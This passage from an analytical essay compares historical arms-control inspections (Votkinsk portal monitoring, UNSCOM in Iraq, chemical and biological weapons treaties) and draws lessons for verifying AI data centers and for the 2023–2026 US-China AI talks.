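A ban on making any INF missiles had seemed to remove the need for permanent monitoring of factories, until the Soviets revealed in October 1987 that the first stage of the SS-25 looked much like that of the banned SS-20. They assembled both missiles at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow.

American inspectors therefore needed to know that no SS-20s were leaving the plant inside SS-25 canisters. Opening and examining every missile would have taught them a great deal about a modern weapon that the Soviets were entitled to keep. The Soviets offered a permanent post outside the factory instead, reviving an earlier American idea.

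The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official inspection history, explains how the post worked. The second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 metres long, and that of an SS-25 was 3.07 metres long. To tell the two missiles apart, inspectors needed little more than a measurement accurate to less than 20 centimetres. They could not enter the plant, so they checked what came out:

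1. Inspectors measured and weighed any railcar that was large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile.
2. If it might contain one, a cable pulled the railcar through an X-ray system called CargoScan, which showed the dimensions of the missile inside its closed canister.
3. Eight times a year, inspectors could choose a canister and have it opened so that they could look inside.

American engineers had started work on ways to monitor factory gates well before the treaty. The Defense Department asked Sandia National Laboratories for them in late 1983, after the first round of talks collapsed. Sandia was working on specific designs by 1986, and built a full-scale demonstration site.

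In exchange, the Soviets could station up to 30 inspectors, the same number as the Americans had at Votkinsk, at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. The United States had no factory with the same problem as Votkinsk, so the Soviets had much less to check, but the arrangement treated both governments equally.

Soviet fears of exposure continued under CargoScan. The Soviets accused the Americans of collecting images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed. In early 1990 they raised objections about safety, operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. On 9 March they took a missile away without an X-ray, although they opened its canister for inspectors, and sent out two more railcars that CargoScan had not examined.

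James Baker, the US secretary of state, protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from both sides then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns while keeping the system effective. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the system was working by the end of March.

The objection to magnetic tape resembles Daley's later worry about stored monitoring data. Even when a sensor measures only what an agreement requires, the host needs a way to check what the inspectors record and keep.

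### Better inspections, a new estimate or a political thaw?

Coe and Vaynman emphasise that negotiators designed less revealing inspections and that both sides came to see the risk as mild. The improved design explains the Votkinsk arrangement well, and it explains why the United States could accept a treaty after deciding that its own first proposal was too dangerous.

But better design cannot explain the Soviet change of mind, because the Soviets accepted the principle of inspection before they knew how limited it would be. The Politburo accepted inspections of military exercises in August 1986, more than a year before anyone settled the arrangements for Votkinsk. In April 1987 the Soviets were offering access inside their factories, which would have revealed more than an X-ray machine at the gate.

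A lower estimate of the harm from exposure fits the Soviet timing much better. The Politburo debated exactly this question, and the civilian leaders overruled the general who feared exposure most because they had decided that inspectors were less dangerous than they once thought. American officials, however, became more worried about unlimited inspection when they looked closely at reciprocal access. They came to see the risk as mild only after they had reduced what inspectors could visit.

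Gorbachev's wider aims also mattered. He wanted to halve strategic nuclear weapons before Reagan left office, and saw an INF treaty as a step towards that. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to separate INF from missile defence. Yakovlev argued mainly that Reagan was politically weak, so only a major new initiative could start serious talks. He thought it would also limit the damage in Europe from the resumption of Soviet nuclear tests.

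Within five months Gorbachev had dropped the link to missile defence, accepted a worldwide ban, agreed to give up 239 new SS-23 missiles that his generals wanted to keep, and offered extensive inspection. He probably made so many concessions at once because he wanted the agreement. A lower estimate of the risk from inspectors could explain only the offer of inspection.

Still, relations were not warm in the spring of 1987. The US Senate urged Shultz to stay away from Moscow because Marine guards at the American embassy had been accused of spying, though the case turned out to rest on false confessions. After Shultz's visit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that their conversation had been "good but empty". Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador, later described the new Soviet position on verification as a symbol of growing trust. Accepting inspectors therefore helped produce the thaw and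 was partly a result of it.

Of these explanations, only the thaw could count as a change in security framing, and a limited one. Both governments still treated nuclear missiles as a matter of national survival. But their leaders put more weight on the danger of nuclear war, which the treaty's preamble says would be devastating for all mankind, and less on the danger they posed to each other.

The new Soviet estimate is harder to classify. It was mostly a factual judgment about what foreigners would find and whether it would help them in a war. But Shevardnadze also argued that much of what the generals called security was really embarrassment, and his colleagues agreed. They still saw the army and its missiles as vital, but they stopped accepting "security" as a sufficient reason for keeping the army's condition secret. A government might similarly decide that some of the secrecy around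 its AI projects protects officials or companies more than the country, and still take AI just as seriously.

### Did the Americans want what they asked for?

The United States asked for access to suspect sites in March 1987, but dropped the idea by the end of the year, after Gorbachev offered extensive inspection in April. Coe and Vaynman argue that American officials had rarely needed to study how inspection might harm their own security, because they expected the Soviets to refuse it. Jack Mendelson, an arms control expert who wrote about the talks in 1987, thought the administration had been slow to realize that inspections would also apply to the United States and its allies. He noted that reports of an intense internal debate began to appear as a treaty became likely.

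This does not prove that the demand was a bluff. Gorbachev's acceptance of a complete ban in July gave the Americans a good reason to ask for less, at about the time they were growing more alarmed about reciprocal access. Some of that alarm predated the Soviet offer. On 11 March, the day before the Americans presented their verification proposals, the Christian Science Monitor reported fears of "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities".

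The United States also kept most of its demands after the Soviets accepted inspection. Its negotiators continued to press for surprise visits and the right to search after it was clear that the Soviets might agree, and they accepted the same treatment at American bases. This suggests that they were not making these demands only to have them refused.

The United States dropped the demand that could have exposed the most American secrets. Officials probably hadn't fully worked out the consequences of that demand until they faced the prospect of such inspections themselves. Public calls for intrusive inspection of AI projects could be just as untested. They are a poor guide to what a government would accept until its own intelligence agencies and AI companies have considered a visit from the other side's inspectors.

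## Iraq, 1991–2003: refusal of access read as proof of cheating

American negotiators narrowed their INF demands in 1987 because Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in the United States. After a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN sent inspectors to disarm Iraq. This time, the United States could press for more access without having to grant any in return.

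By 1996 Iraq had no active programme to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but it kept blocking inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that it was armed. Coe and Vaynman treat Iraq as a case in which fear of exposure made a deal impossible. They rely heavily on a 2018 study by the security scholar Gregory Koblentz. He used recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, which American forces captured after the 2003 invasion.

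### What the inspectors could enter

The United Nations' *UNSCOM*, a chronology of the inspections, begins with Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991. The resolution required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled nuclear weapons, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Economic sanctions would stay in place until Iraq had disarmed.

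On paper, UN inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq. In July 1991 Iraq promised them immediate and unimpeded access, including the right to stop vehicles on the road. The Security Council declared that UNSCOM, the UN inspection body, would alone decide which sites and documents to inspect. But Iraq did not accept a further resolution on long-term monitoring until November 1993. According to the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the 2003 invasion, Iraq held out because it equated the presence of inspectors with continued sanctions.

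The United States wanted this much access because watching from outside had failed. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter by a presidential commission that investigated American intelligence, describes the shock of discovering after the war that Iraq had hidden a large, sophisticated nuclear programme.

### When Iraq did have something to hide

Iraq began obstructing inspectors almost at once. In June 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep them away from vehicles carrying nuclear equipment. That September Iraqi personnel held a team in a car park for four days because the team would not hand back documents about nuclear weapons. In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks. According to the United Nations chronology, their findings there were consistent with material having been removed during the delay.

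Suspicion was justified in these years. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured Iraqi records, describes Iraq's policy of admitting only what the inspectors already knew. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with records that could have proved their destruction. It hoped to make its false declarations true before anyone could check them, but as a result it could not prove its compliance later.

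In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Expecting him to tell everything, Iraq admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons and led inspectors to boxes of documents on Kamel's chicken farm. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to disclose the programmes. At the time, the disclosures convinced Western analysts that Iraq was skilled at deception and confessed only when caught.

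After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group reported in *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of its final report, that Iraq's weapons capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991". It also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended. This second finding is less certain, because the group found no written plan and relied heavily on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution.

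### Palaces and bodyguards

After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had hidden so much. The investigation led to the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. Inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about the men who protected him.

In March 1996 Iraq delayed inspectors at five sites for up to 17 hours, and in June it refused them entry to others. The head of UNSCOM then agreed to special procedures for "sensitive sites" that took Iraqi security concerns into account. Disputes continued, and in September 1997 inspectors waiting to enter one such site filmed Iraqis moving files, burning documents and dumping ash into a river. No outside observer could tell whether the papers concerned weapons or Saddam's guards.

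That autumn Iraq began turning inspectors away from "presidential sites", and by January 1998 it claimed that eight were off limits. Coe and Vaynman point out that Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide serious weapons work, so a thorough inspection had to include them. But Saddam also lived in them, and a visit could reveal his security arrangements and how to defeat them.

Koblentz offers two kinds of evidence that this worried Iraq. In the captured recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime's internal security. The pattern of obstruction also fits, since almost all the visits Iraq blocked involved sites connected with Saddam's protection.

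In February 1998 the UN secretary-general negotiated a compromise that got inspectors into the palaces. Under the memorandum, a special group would enter the eight sites by agreed procedures, and the UN promised to respect Iraq's concerns about security, sovereignty and dignity. Inspectors had completed a first visit to all eight by 4 April. This was managed access, so Iraq's refusal was not absolute. However, Iraq knew weeks ahead that the visits were coming, so it had time to remove anything incriminating.

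### American intelligence and the UN teams

Saddam had good reason to be afraid, because throughout this period the United States was secretly helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. A 2001 State Department memo published by the National Security Archive describes the Clinton administration's support for regime change through money and weapons for opposition groups.

Coe and Vaynman, citing Koblentz, report that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In January 1999 the New York Times and the Washington Post reported that the United States had collected intelligence through UNSCOM. Other governments were involved too. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, titled one chapter of his book "Working with Israel" (Ekéus 2023).

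UNSCOM was poorly suited to be the trusted third party that Coe and Vaynman recommend, because it had many American staff and used a U-2 spy plane supplied by the United States. In October 1997 Iraq demanded that the Americans leave and that the UN stop using the U-2. The following January it stopped working with one team, saying that too many of its members were American or British. The Security Council called these demands unacceptable, and the UN chronology describes the January complaint as a pretext. The complaint may have been a pretext, but a government that wanted to keep out American spies would have made the same one.

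### How each refusal raised the next demand

Koblentz's account implies a spiral:

1. Inspectors ask to enter a site that might contain evidence of weapons, but would also show them how Saddam protects himself.
2. Iraq delays them or turns them away.
3. American officials, who underestimate the danger to Saddam, conclude that he is hiding weapons.
4. The inspectors and the governments behind them demand wider access, especially to the organisations responsible for the obstruction.
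5. Those organisations guard Saddam, so the new demand threatens him more than the last one did.

The third step depends on what the observer thinks an innocent government would do. Suppose an official thinks Iraq is as likely to be armed as disarmed, and that an armed Iraq would refuse a palace inspection 90% of the time. If the official believes a disarmed Iraq would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the official's estimate of the chance that Iraq is armed from 50% to 90%. If the official realises that a disarmed Iraq would refuse 80% of the time, for fear of a coup, the same refusal raises the estimate only to 53%.

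American leaders mostly took Iraq's refusals of access as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that senior officials held this view, while some intelligence analysts suggested Iraq might also be protecting the regime. The Wisconsin Project's pre-invasion article *Iraq* described more than seven years of Iraqi tricks as "all aimed at protecting" weapons programmes. The White House also published a list of Iraqi refusals before the war.

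The two governments disagreed about how much an inspection would expose, a possibility that Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out.

The Security Council also answered refusals with stronger demands. On 12 June 1996 it called for immediate and unrestricted access, and Iraq turned away another team the next day. A year later, after further refusals, the Council suspended its regular reviews of the sanctions, so Iraq could expect to gain less by cooperating.

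Eventually American analysts discounted even evidence that pointed to Iraq's innocence. The presidential commission found that they had "shifted the burden of proof" and wanted evidence that Iraq did not have banned weapons. When Iraq bought high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies decided they were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. According to Time's summary of the CIA's declassified account of its mistake, the agency believed Saddam was still lying about having such weapons because he had lied about it before.

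The inspectors' departure made this harder to correct. UNSCOM left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and Iraq never let it return. A later CIA review found that pre-war analysis relied heavily on untested assumptions and on information from before late 1998.

### Inspectors return, but the war goes ahead

Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, when an American invasion looked likely. UNMOVIC, which had succeeded UNSCOM, carried out the inspections. Its head, Hans Blix, later recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence for the inspectors. In January 2003 he reported that Iraq had "on the whole cooperated rather well". According to MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003), inspectors had by then investigated every site that the United States and Britain had named as a possible weapons plant.

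France, Germany and Russia argued that the inspections were working and should continue, according to the National Security Archive. The United States and Britain invaded in March.

Coe and Vaynman argue that without the danger to his regime, Saddam would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and the war would not have happened. This is probably too strong. In April 2002 President George W. Bush told an interviewer that he had made up his mind that Saddam "needs to go", and by July his national security adviser had told a colleague that the decision was made. The spiral helps to explain why American officials were so sure that Iraq had weapons, but it explains the invasion less well, since greater access in 2002 did not stop it.

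### Was Saddam bluffing Iran?

A popular explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, so he could not let inspectors prove otherwise. *Beware of Dog*, an article in a student journal, defends this view using his FBI interrogations after his capture. The Iraq Survey Group also identified Iran as the main reason Saddam wanted to rebuild his arsenal, but wanting to rebuild it does not show that he was pretending to still have it.

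According to Coe and Vaynman, Koblentz found nothing to corroborate the bluff and ample evidence against it. *Sanctions with Inspectors* also reports no new support for it in the Iraqi records. Recordings of private meetings are better evidence of what Saddam was thinking in the 1990s than his statements to his captors in 2004. The bluff also doesn't explain why Iraq concentrated its obstruction on palaces and security offices, since shutting inspectors out of an ordinary factory would have created just as much doubt in Tehran.

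A stronger alternative to Koblentz's explanation is that Saddam stopped expecting any reward for cooperating. He told advisers several times that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, publicly rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Iraq announced in August 1998 that it would stop cooperating, four months after inspectors toured the palaces and three months after UNSCOM's chairman reported sufficient access. Despair about sanctions can explain that timing more easily than fear of what inspectors would see in the palaces.

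Koblentz's explanation still accounts better for which sites Iraq blocked. The American goal of overthrowing Saddam contributed to both problems by making inspection dangerous for him and sanctions relief unlikely. If Saddam expected nothing in return for complying, he had little reason to admit even inspectors who could learn nothing about his security.

### A defeated country under inspection

Iraq accepted inspection as a condition of the ceasefire, under sanctions and the threat of renewed attack, rather than negotiating limits with an equal. Keiger (2006) compares it with Germany after 1919, where the victors also enforced disarmament on a country they had beaten. Because force can secure access that a treaty would not, Iraq is poor evidence of how much access a powerful state would accept voluntarily. New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq* credits inspectors with finding Iraq's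 outlawed weapons and overseeing their destruction by 1997, despite the obstruction.

Saddam was protecting his life and his rule. A government guarding an AI project would mostly fear losing a technical lead, which is serious but would rarely endanger its leaders' lives or rule, so it might be more willing to compromise. The same spiral of refusal and suspicion could still develop around a data center if outsiders did not know what else the host kept there.

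Iraq also does not show that security framing raised the demand for verification. US officials already regarded Iraqi weapons as a grave threat in 1991, and the demand for access grew that year and again after 1995 because investigators discovered that Iraq had deceived them. A government with a better record might have met less suspicion when it refused access.

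## Chemical and biological weapons: inspecting industries with commercial secrets

Iraq admitted inspectors because it had lost a war. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to admit them voluntarily, often into privately owned factories. The Biological Weapons Convention bans similar weapons but has no inspectors. Governments treated both kinds of weapon as serious security threats, and both treaties affect industries with valuable trade secrets. Comparing the two may therefore show which kind of secrecy keeps inspectors out.

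### How inspectors got into chemical plants

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical weapons, and reservations by its members largely reduced it to a promise not to use them first. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, also bans making and possessing them. But weapons and ordinary goods share ingredients. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint ink and can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step, so checking compliance with the ban meant inspecting commercial factories.

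Governments declare plants that work with certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations. The inspectors may not take instructions from any government. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that they establish the facts, while judging compliance is a political process centred on the OPCW's Executive Council of member governments. This arrangement is close to the use of a trusted third party, which Coe and Vaynman recommend.

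Chemical firms pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets, according to Vaynman and Volpe. The British government consulted its chemical industry intensively before the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect, according to guidance from its energy department, DESNZ. Guidance from India's National Authority CWC makes the officials who escort inspectors responsible for protecting a plant's confidential information.

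The main American chemical trade association helped shape the inspection rules and urged the Senate to approve the treaty. It had a commercial reason to support the treaty, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined.

### What a host may cover

Routine inspections cover only declared plants. To look for hidden ones, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The United States proposed a very broad version of this right in 1984. After the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, American officials grew more concerned about their own secret sites, much as they had in the INF talks, and by 1991 they supported more protection for the inspected country.

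The rules appear in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. A challenge inspection would run as follows:

1. A member names a site and explains its suspicion. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members.
2. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. None of them may come from the accusing or the accused state.
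3. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Staff and their private cars can leave unsearched.
4. The two sides negotiate over the boundary of the site and what the inspectors may see inside. The host must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival.
5. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to extend it.

The host could therefore have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. That is plenty of time to remove documents, although large equipment would be hard to move unnoticed once the vehicle checks began. Inspectors can also take air, soil and waste samples around the perimeter while they wait.

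Once they are inside, managed access allows the host to:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computers and turn off instruments that display data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain listed chemicals or their breakdown products
- have inspectors choose a set number or share of the buildings, instead of entering them all
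- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

The limit on sample analysis is particularly useful because a test that shows only whether a nerve agent is present reveals very little about how a company makes its pesticides. Limiting the number of buildings inspectors can enter reduces assurance more. If three of a site's 40 buildings contained weapons work and inspectors could pick ten at random, they would have a 59% chance of entering at least one of the three.

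The host can take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors may not seek information clearly unrelated to compliance, and must discard any irrelevant material they collect.

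British officials tried out such inspections at their own government's facilities and concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, provided the host prepared carefully (Tucker, 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). They also found that inspectors became suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful. These exercises show that managed access can work when nobody is cheating and neither side expects the other to exploit what it sees.

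### A right that no government has used

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for inspectors. Tucker suggests that reasons for hesitation include the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear of a retaliatory inspection. An inspection that found nothing convincing could also damage the treaty's credibility.

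The voting rule was meant to stop a violator's allies from blocking an inspection, but it has no effect unless a state requests one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected state. They propose that under an AI treaty, unusual computing patterns should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

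Routine checks can miss violations, as they did in Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by the following year. Yet *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that Bashar al-Assad's government went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW investigated through special missions rather than a challenge inspection, and its members were divided over whether it should identify the attackers.

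The 1998 US law implementing the treaty also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty gives hosts no right to refuse entry altogether. The treaty is therefore good evidence that governments will accept routine visits to commercial plants, but much weaker evidence that a great power would let inspectors into a secret military site at a rival's request.

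Even the routine work depends on political support. In *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Deutsch (2026) reported in November that the OPCW lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The OPCW's head planned to pause operations in December, and the organization might have to stop destroying banned munitions in Syria, whose new government has cooperated since Assad fell in 2024.

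### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no formal verification system. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations.

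In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, and the talks collapsed. The American government gave three main reasons:

- **Inspection would not catch cheating.** As Daley notes, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. A violator could also destroy its stock before inspectors arrived and later regrow it from a tiny sample.
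- **Inspectors could learn biodefence secrets.** Laboratories that develop vaccines and detectors study dangerous germs, and their work can reveal which attacks a country is unable to stop. It can also look like weapons research. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that an American defence project had built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same.
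- **Companies could lose trade secrets.** A drug company's most valuable possession may be a strain of microbe or the way it grows one.

The biodefence objection is the one to expect from the argument about AI, since the government feared that inspectors would learn something useful to an enemy. The doubt about catching cheats is a separate concern that inspection would reveal too little about compliance. If both objections are right, a country that accepts inspection exposes its secrets and gets little assurance in return.

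The stated reasons may not be the whole explanation. George W. Bush's administration, which had taken office that January, was sceptical of several international agreements and announced US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty that December. Daley adds that governments also disagreed about export controls. Importing countries wanted fewer restrictions on buying biological materials and equipment, a dispute that would have existed even without inspections.

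Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. By the second day of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 90.6% of its final report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports on the talks. But the group works by consensus, and any government can reopen text it has accepted until all of them agree on the whole report. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

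CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that the August session ended with only a brief procedural report and further revisions to the draft. The group's last session was due to open on 7 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. CBW Events also notes that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the treaty some of the credit. A ban without inspectors may still discourage governments from acquiring a weapon, even if it cannot show that they have complied.

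### How much the technology explains

Vaynman and Volpe would expect biological weapons to be hard to control, because the military uses of modern biotechnology are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology is highly integrated into both the military and the civilian economy.

They judge distinguishability, or how easily observers can tell military from civilian uses. The criteria are physical appearance, how much military and civilian development overlap, where and how states deploy the technology, and how quickly states could convert civilian equipment. A warship scores well because of its heavy guns and armour, while a microbe with both medical and military uses scores badly. They judge integration, or breadth of use, by how many tasks the technology performs and how cheaply people can adopt it, and they score the armed forces and the civilian economy separately.

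Some of their 24 technologies changed category over time, so their case studies cover 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements in both. | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with outside monitoring or restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, including ones with intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes, including drones, cyber weapons and biotechnology since 1953. One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. |

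Cases in which a technology changed category are the most persuasive, because they allow a comparison over time. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence agencies were confident that they could tell scientific satellites from weapons. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit. In the 1970s satellites took on many more military and commercial tasks, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban could not be verified and that inspections could expose sensitive information.

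The theory also offers another explanation for the failed missile freeze of 1964. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles then used the same boosters and launch sites, whereas by the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and looked quite different.

The comparison between chemical and biological weapons is less convincing. Vaynman and Volpe describe both weapons as confined to specialised military units, and both industries as central to the modern economy. Yet they classify chemical technology as having few uses, because it has a limited role in armies, and modern biotechnology as having many. If the two technologies have the same pattern of use, that pattern cannot explain why only one treaty has inspectors.

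Differences in what inspectors can detect seem more important. Sarin has no civilian use, so finding it or its breakdown products in a factory is strong evidence of a violation. Dangerous germs occur in nature and in legitimate laboratories, so finding one may prove nothing. To learn more, inspectors might have to examine the strain itself or how the laboratory uses it, which is what a company or a biodefence programme would most want to hide. Managed access works better for chemicals because a simple test can largely settle whether there was a violation.

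### Company secrets and state secrets

Governments regarded both chemical and biological weapons as security threats, so security framing alone cannot explain why only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Trade secrets alone cannot explain it either, because both industries had them. During the chemical talks, companies asked for protection of their secrets and accepted inspection once the rules provided it. We would expect this if commercial secrecy was the main obstacle to inspection.

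Nuclear inspection raised a similar problem in 1967, when West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. But they recognised that inspectors could also show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack. A government may therefore accept some commercial risk because inspection makes it safer.

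American drug companies supported the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention much less than chemical companies had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, and their trade association opposed routine visits. The protocol would have brought them little extra trade, and a stolen strain could be worth more than anything an inspector might learn from seeing a chemical plant. Their opposition surely made the protocol harder to defend in Washington.

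However, European governments, whose own drug companies also had valuable secrets, were willing to continue with the protocol. This suggests that industry opposition alone did not decide the American position. Biodefence and doubts about verification probably also mattered, though it is hard to say how much without the internal records. The chemical treaty had industry support partly because its inspections were designed to protect companies' secrets. Industry support therefore helps to explain the different outcomes, but less than it might first appear.

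### Where AI data centers fit

Vaynman and Volpe place AI among the hardest technologies to control. They expect the difference between military and civilian systems to lie deep in the software, and they expect both armies and companies to use AI for many purposes. This is a forecast rather than a finding, because their study covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not components such as microprocessors. They suggest regulating what states do with AI rather than which systems they possess, but acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

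Data centers are easier to observe than the software they run. Daley places large AI computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology in ease of observation, because they are big industrial sites that need a lot of power and cooling. Their supply chain is also unusually concentrated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. Both this paper and *The Manhattan Trap* assume that training stays large and concentrated.

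Inspectors can measure compute, so a limit on it resembles the chemical test. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that under a ban on dangerous capabilities, inspectors would have to judge what a system could do, which is closer to the problem with biology. The chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change so much within 6 to 24 months that inspectors would need to keep revising their procedures for AI.

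The range of uses for data centers seems to make them harder to inspect than chemical plants. The chemical industry supplies much of the economy, but a commercial pesticide factory usually has few military secrets. A single data center may hold both company and intelligence secrets, as Daley warns. Confidentiality rules might satisfy the company, as they did in the chemical industry, but the government might still be unwilling to admit a rival's inspectors. Managed access for AI would have to protect both kinds of secret.

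AI companies may also need a reason to support inspection. Belfield proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if international inspectors have certified their AI regulation, much as the chemical weapons treaty restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. That could be a strong incentive for countries that depend on imported chips. It would have less effect on the United States, which controls much of the supply, or on China, which is trying to make its own.

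## What the United States and China have asked of each other on AI, 2023–2026

The United States and China develop the world's most capable AI models, and in 2026 their governments opened a dialogue about the risks. By late November they had agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. American officials also announced an understanding that humans would stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither agreement provides for inspection.

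In the official texts, neither government asks to inspect the other's laboratories or data centers. The demand for verification has come mainly from AI company employees, a chief executive and a think tank, which weakens an argument about how governments behave.

### Two promises from the Biden years

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The talks produced no concrete agreement.

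Both governments already treated AI as a security matter by the time of the Geneva talks. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on national security grounds since October 2022. The talks therefore can't show how the two governments behaved before they treated AI this way.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met again, in Lima, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They announced no way to verify the commitment. Inspectors would have to study a country's nuclear command system to confirm that a person must approve every launch, and a state would be very reluctant to show that system to a rival. But neither country had an obvious reason to break the commitment, so they had little need for proof.

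### What each side wanted in 2026

The talks restarted after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the leaders agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Quartz (2026). China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones.

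Shortly before the first meeting, Chen (2026) reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that, according to anonymous sources, Washington wanted to cooperate with China on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. The sources said Washington had also suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks.

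The United States also wanted to bring up distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another, usually more powerful one. It suspected Chinese companies of copying American models this way.

China's aims are harder to establish. According to a commentary from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda, leaving the United States to propose many of the topics. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Reuters that Chinese officials had asked whether the United States regulated its most advanced models strictly enough. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Xi also wanted looser American controls on chip exports.

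A blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that any limits on the most advanced AI must apply equally to American and Chinese models. This is the closest thing in the reporting to an official Chinese position on limits, but a blog post does not commit the government.

### The incident channel

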